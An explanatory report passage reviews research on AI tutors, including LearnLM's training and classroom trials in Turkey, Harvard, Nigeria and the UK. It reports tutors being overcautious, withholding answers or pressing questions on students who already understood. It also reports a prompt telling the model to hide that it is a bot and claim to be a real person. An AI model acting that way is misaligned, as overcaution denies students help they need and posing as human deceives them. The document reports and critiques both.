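After fine-tuning on Polygence's lessons, the models moved towards the human figures on all these measures. The student's share of the words roughly doubled, and conversations had about 50 percent more turns.

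The gap matters for active construction, since a student who supplies a tenth of the words has little room to explain. But the human sessions were spoken, while the models exchanged text with a simulated student, and people generally speak in shorter turns than they write. The researchers also concede that a model could do well on these measures if a prompt told it what to do, so the figures are better evidence of how models behave by default than of the limits of prompting. The two lead authors work for a company that sells human tutoring.

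Google's researchers had returned to prompting. After hearing from schools and software companies, the LearnLM Team (2024) decided that no single definition of good tutoring could suit every age, subject and culture. These schools and companies most wanted a tutor that followed the teacher's instructions even when a student tried to get round them. The team therefore trained a model to follow whatever teaching method its instructions specify. *LearnLM* cites the Mollicks' prompts as examples of the kind of detailed instructions the team meant. The model receives its instructions before the conversation starts and gives them precedence over what the student types, whereas students had pasted in the 2023 prompt themselves.

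Each training conversation began with a different instruction describing how the tutor should behave. Vague instructions were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them. People then judged replies by how well they followed the instruction, and the team used those judgements in reinforcement learning, which worked much better than imitation alone. A complete answer would normally earn a high rating, but under this method it earns a low one if the teacher has told the tutor to withhold it.

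To test LearnLM, education experts played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the conversations. On average they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31 percent, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 percent and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13 percent. These figures measure strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of experts who chose each model. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because LearnLM was that model with teaching data added to its post-training. This result supports the view that default chatbots answer too readily because of how developers train them, and that developers can change this.

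The experts who played the students were less impressed. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two models. Some praised it for making them work out the answer, while one complained that it was "too reticent to help" when the student clearly needed the answer. Early versions of Jurenka and colleagues' tutor had also frustrated people with unnecessary questions, so the team made later versions more willing to answer. A rule never to give the answer, like the one in the Mollicks' 2024 prompt, can therefore be too strict. The LearnLM Team did not measure learning and said it was unclear how well high ratings for teaching would translate into better results for students. Researchers later measured learning in a UK trial.

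## Classroom trials of AI tutors, 2024 to 2026

Four trials in Turkey, the United States, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, published in 2024 and 2025, measured how much students learned from AI tutors. They are relevant to the Mollicks' claim that a chatbot helps students learn only when someone has told it how to teach. The Turkish trial tested this claim most directly, because it was the only one that gave some students a plain chatbot and others a guided one.

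### Plain and guided versions of GPT-4

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Pennsylvania, thank Lilach Mollick for her feedback. A journal published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

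About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then worked on practice problems. Some classes had only their books and notes for this practice. Others also had either a plain or a guided version of GPT-4. Finally, everyone took an exam without books, notes or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

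The plain version looked like ChatGPT, but in its prompt the model was given the problem and told to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The prompt included no guidance on how to teach. A model with these instructions will usually give the answer to a student who asks for it.

The guided version's prompt instructed the model to ask for the student's own work first, to start with as little help as possible and never to give the full solution. For every problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. For a problem asking for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0, the prompt gave the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and the steps leading to it. It noted that a student might take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3 because the equation is not yet in the form *y* = *mx* + *c*. If a student had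 made no progress, it suggested first asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table shows the control group's average scores, and the scores that the researchers' estimates imply for comparable students with AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
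| Guided GPT-4 | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain version raised practice scores by 48 percent, but students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than the control group on the exam, a loss of 5.4 points or about 0.2 standard deviations. The loss almost disappeared with the guided version.

The guided version removed the loss but produced no clear gain. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as the control group, who practised from books, but did no better on the exam. A benefit of more than about 0.08 standard deviations is unlikely, given the estimate's margin of error. Four sessions may be too few for a larger gain, and the control group was practising too, but the result gives no evidence that the guided tutor taught students more than a textbook did.

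The plain version seems to have done harm because students copied its answers, rather than because many of them were wrong. Its users mostly just asked for the answer, while students with the guided version increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. When the researchers asked the plain version for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no detectable effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem, and students who had studied the faulty solutions would probably have repeated the errors.

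Students who used the plain version did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided version thought they had done better on the exam than they had. These misjudgments support the Mollicks' rule that a tutor should test students' understanding instead of asking them whether they understand.

The trial gives the best evidence that design matters, but it can't show which part of the design prevented the harm, because the guided version both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions. The Mollicks' general prompt supplies no solutions, so a student using it with the same model might have received hints that led to a wrong answer. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which makes the teachers' solutions less necessary but also gives students better answers to copy.

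### Gains at Harvard and in Nigeria

Students in a Harvard physics course learned more from an AI tutor than from a class. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary results for 194 students in autumn 2023. In the first week, one group attended class while the other worked with the tutor at home, and the groups swapped the next week. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students solve problems together with feedback from an instructor.

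The average test score after the lesson was 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. The Gazette's statement that students gained about twice as much with the tutor refers to their improvement since a test before the lesson. If the gain was exactly double, the average on that first test was 2.8.

According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the tutor had the correct solutions and the feedback notes that Gregory Kestin, the lecturer who led the study with Kelly Miller, planned to use in class. Its instructions limited replies to a few sentences and one step at a time, and required it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. It could therefore eventually give the answer, which the Mollicks' 2024 tutor may not do.

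This was a small trial of two lessons, and students took the test right after each one. They could also work at their own pace with the tutor, but not in class. No group used a plain chatbot, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the instructions. Kestin does not want the tutor to replace classes. He thinks it is best for introducing a topic before class, when it needs to know little about the individual student.

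The Nigerian trial used prompts that came partly from the Mollicks' work. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) is a World Bank evaluation of an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City. Over six weeks in June and July 2024, students aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task, but did not teach the material.

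The prompts gave the model the role of tutor, used names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria and included retrieval practice. De Simone and colleagues say some of the prompt structures came from a 2023 paper by the Mollicks. This was probably *Assigning AI*, because they separately cite the Mollicks' other 2023 paper for the phrase "force multiplier". The programme did not revisit earlier topics, and the researchers suggest adding this in future.

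A lottery among volunteers decided who could join the programme. Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who did not. But the test also covered AI and digital skills, where the programme gave its students an obvious advantage. The effect on the English questions alone was 0.24. On the schools' regular English exam, which covered much more than the six weeks of sessions, it was 0.21. The exam result is the most convincing because the researchers did not design that exam around the programme.

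The control group had no after-school programme. At the average attendance of 72 percent, students with a place received about 13 extra hours of English practice, and many other uses of that time, such as working with a partner and a textbook, might also have raised their scores. The researchers reply that extra time with a teacher usually adds little in groups this large, which averaged 30 students. That makes the teachers' presence an unlikely explanation on its own, but it does not rule out the effect of extra practice. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the whole programme, including the prompts, teachers and extra time, than for the chatbot.

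The size of the effect is also uncertain. About 64 percent of the students with a place took the final test, compared with 50 percent of the control group. The effect remained positive when the researchers adjusted for this difference. But when they left out the largest school, which supplied a third of the sample, the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In a World Bank check with the same title as the paper, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure from the data. Their work confirms the calculations but can't resolve these design problems.

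De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. For English, this conversion implies that a normal school year adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the comparison partly reflects how little students usually learn in a year. The pilot cost about $48 per student, and the researchers put the marginal cost at $9, which is encouraging for the Mollicks' argument about access. However, students with better earlier results gained more, so a cheap programme like this could help all students and still widen the gap between them.

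### An AI tutor beside human tutors

The UK trial compared AI with human tutors, but a person checked everything the AI wrote. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools that used Eedi's mathematics platform. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a written hint and others a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, the Google model trained to follow teaching instructions.

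LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. As in the trials in Turkey and at Harvard, the model did not have to work out the subject matter alone.

| Success after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
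| First question in the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because students answered a question on a new topic before getting any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers calculated a 93.6 percent probability that supervised LearnLM was better. A more cautious reading is that it did about as well as the human tutors and possibly somewhat better.

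The supervisors, all experienced teachers, approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged and found five factual errors. Of the messages they changed, 44 percent needed a different pace to avoid exasperating students. LearnLM sometimes kept asking for reasons after a student had found the answer. One tutor described a typical student response as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

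Because the supervisors stepped in at these moments, the results do not show how LearnLM would perform alone. Most of their edits were small, but even a small edit may keep a frustrated student in the conversation. The trial also had no group using a plain chatbot, so it can't show how much of the effect came from LearnLM's training and prompt and how much any capable model would have achieved under supervision.

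LearnLM's prompt departs from the Mollicks' advice in two ways. Its examples of how to check understanding include "Are you happy with how we got to the answer?", the kind of question the Mollicks' 2024 prompt forbids. It also instructs the model "Do not let students know you are a bot" and includes a stock reply reminding rude students that they are speaking to a real person. The Mollicks' 2023 tutor, by contrast, introduces itself as an AI.

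This was partly true in the trial, since a person approved every message, and the researchers had told students that their tutors might use AI. It would be false if a school used the same prompt without supervisors. It would also undermine the Mollicks' rule that students should check what an AI tutor tells them, because students would not know the rule applied.

### Ethan Mollick's reading of the trials

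In *Against "Brain Damage"*, a July 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick concludes that AI can help or hurt learning depending on how students use it. He cites the plain chatbot in Turkey as an example of harm, and the Harvard and Nigerian trials as examples of what good prompting and teacher guidance can achieve. He acknowledges that the Nigerian control group had no programme. He says only that the guided prompt in Turkey eliminated the drop in scores.

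His conclusion fits the Turkish results well. The other two trials give weaker support to the part about prompting, because neither compared a good prompt with a poor one. He also describes the Turkish students as using AI for homework and then doing worse on a final exam. They used it during lessons and took an exam at the end of each session, so the trial did not measure the effects of months of homework with a chatbot.

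The essay includes a tutor prompt that he says "has been used in some education studies", without naming them. Two studies fit the description. Google's researchers used the *Assigning AI* prompt as the comparison for LearnLM-Tutor in 2024, and the prompts in the Nigerian trial drew on the Mollicks' prompt structures. Neither study measured how much students learn from the Mollicks' prompt itself, because the Google study relied on ratings and questionnaires and the Nigerian one tested a whole programme.

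### The evidence in 2026

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) answer with a "conditional yes". They coded 88 studies of AI tutoring from a search that ended in August 2026. Although 77 of the studies evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, only ten measured what people learned, and only one tested delayed recall or transfer to new material. Researchers therefore know much more about whether AI tutoring looks good than about whether the learning lasts. These counts do not mean that the tutors failed, because many of the other studies had different aims, such as building simulated students.

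Adak and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system with two AI characters, in which students who used the system were more engaged than those who only read the material but did not learn significantly more in the short term. They also cite a 2026 experiment on mathematics practice by Oreopoulos and colleagues as evidence that immediate success and lasting learning can diverge. The earlier Turkish practice scores, achieved with a tutor's help, were similarly misleading.

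Some of the newest positive evidence concerns choosing what the student should do next, which the Mollicks' prompts hardly address. In a five-month high-school trial by Chung and colleagues, which Adak and colleagues also review, students did better on an unassisted final exam when software adapted the sequence of problems to them than when the sequence was fixed. According to The Hechinger Report, the software chooses problems based partly on the quality of a student's conversations with the chatbot. A tutor prompt can call for harder or easier questions, but a system that records months of practice can base that choice on much more information.

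Some indirect evidence also suggests that the choice of AI model matters less than how teachers use it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between AI platforms or model versions. But it also found none by subject, type of task or length of use, so it may have been unable to detect such differences. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, also suggests that design may matter more than the model. Its mentor could not supply answers in place of students' own work.

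### When students can leave

The four trials provide little evidence about whether students would choose a guided tutor, because adults or software largely kept them using it. In Turkey, staff stopped students from opening other websites. The Harvard researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom. In Nigeria, teachers walked around the room. In the UK, tutoring began automatically after a mistake, though students could cancel it. At home, a student who is tired of a tutor's questions can ask a default chatbot for the answer.

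Free access seems to produce much less tutoring. Adak and colleagues report that in a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, long-term access did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. Students who have a tutor that requires this work can still use a chatbot to avoid it.

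Students can also try to persuade or trick the tutor into giving them the answer. The guided prompt in Turkey told GPT-4 to ignore requests to role-play or override its instructions, and researchers now test tutors with simulated or real students who press for the answer. Stricter refusals would make this harder, but they would also frustrate students with a good reason to move on, like those in the UK who had already understood the problem. A tutor needs to distinguish between these two groups even though they may type the same thing.

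By September 2025, AI companies had built their own guided tutors into their chatbots, with study mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini and learning mode in Claude. Google has also added LearnLM's teaching abilities to its main Gemini models. Citing reviews of all three modes, the LearnLM Team and Eedi say that AI still struggles to judge when to push students and when to ease off. With these modes, students don't have to find and paste in a tutor prompt, but they still have to choose to use them.
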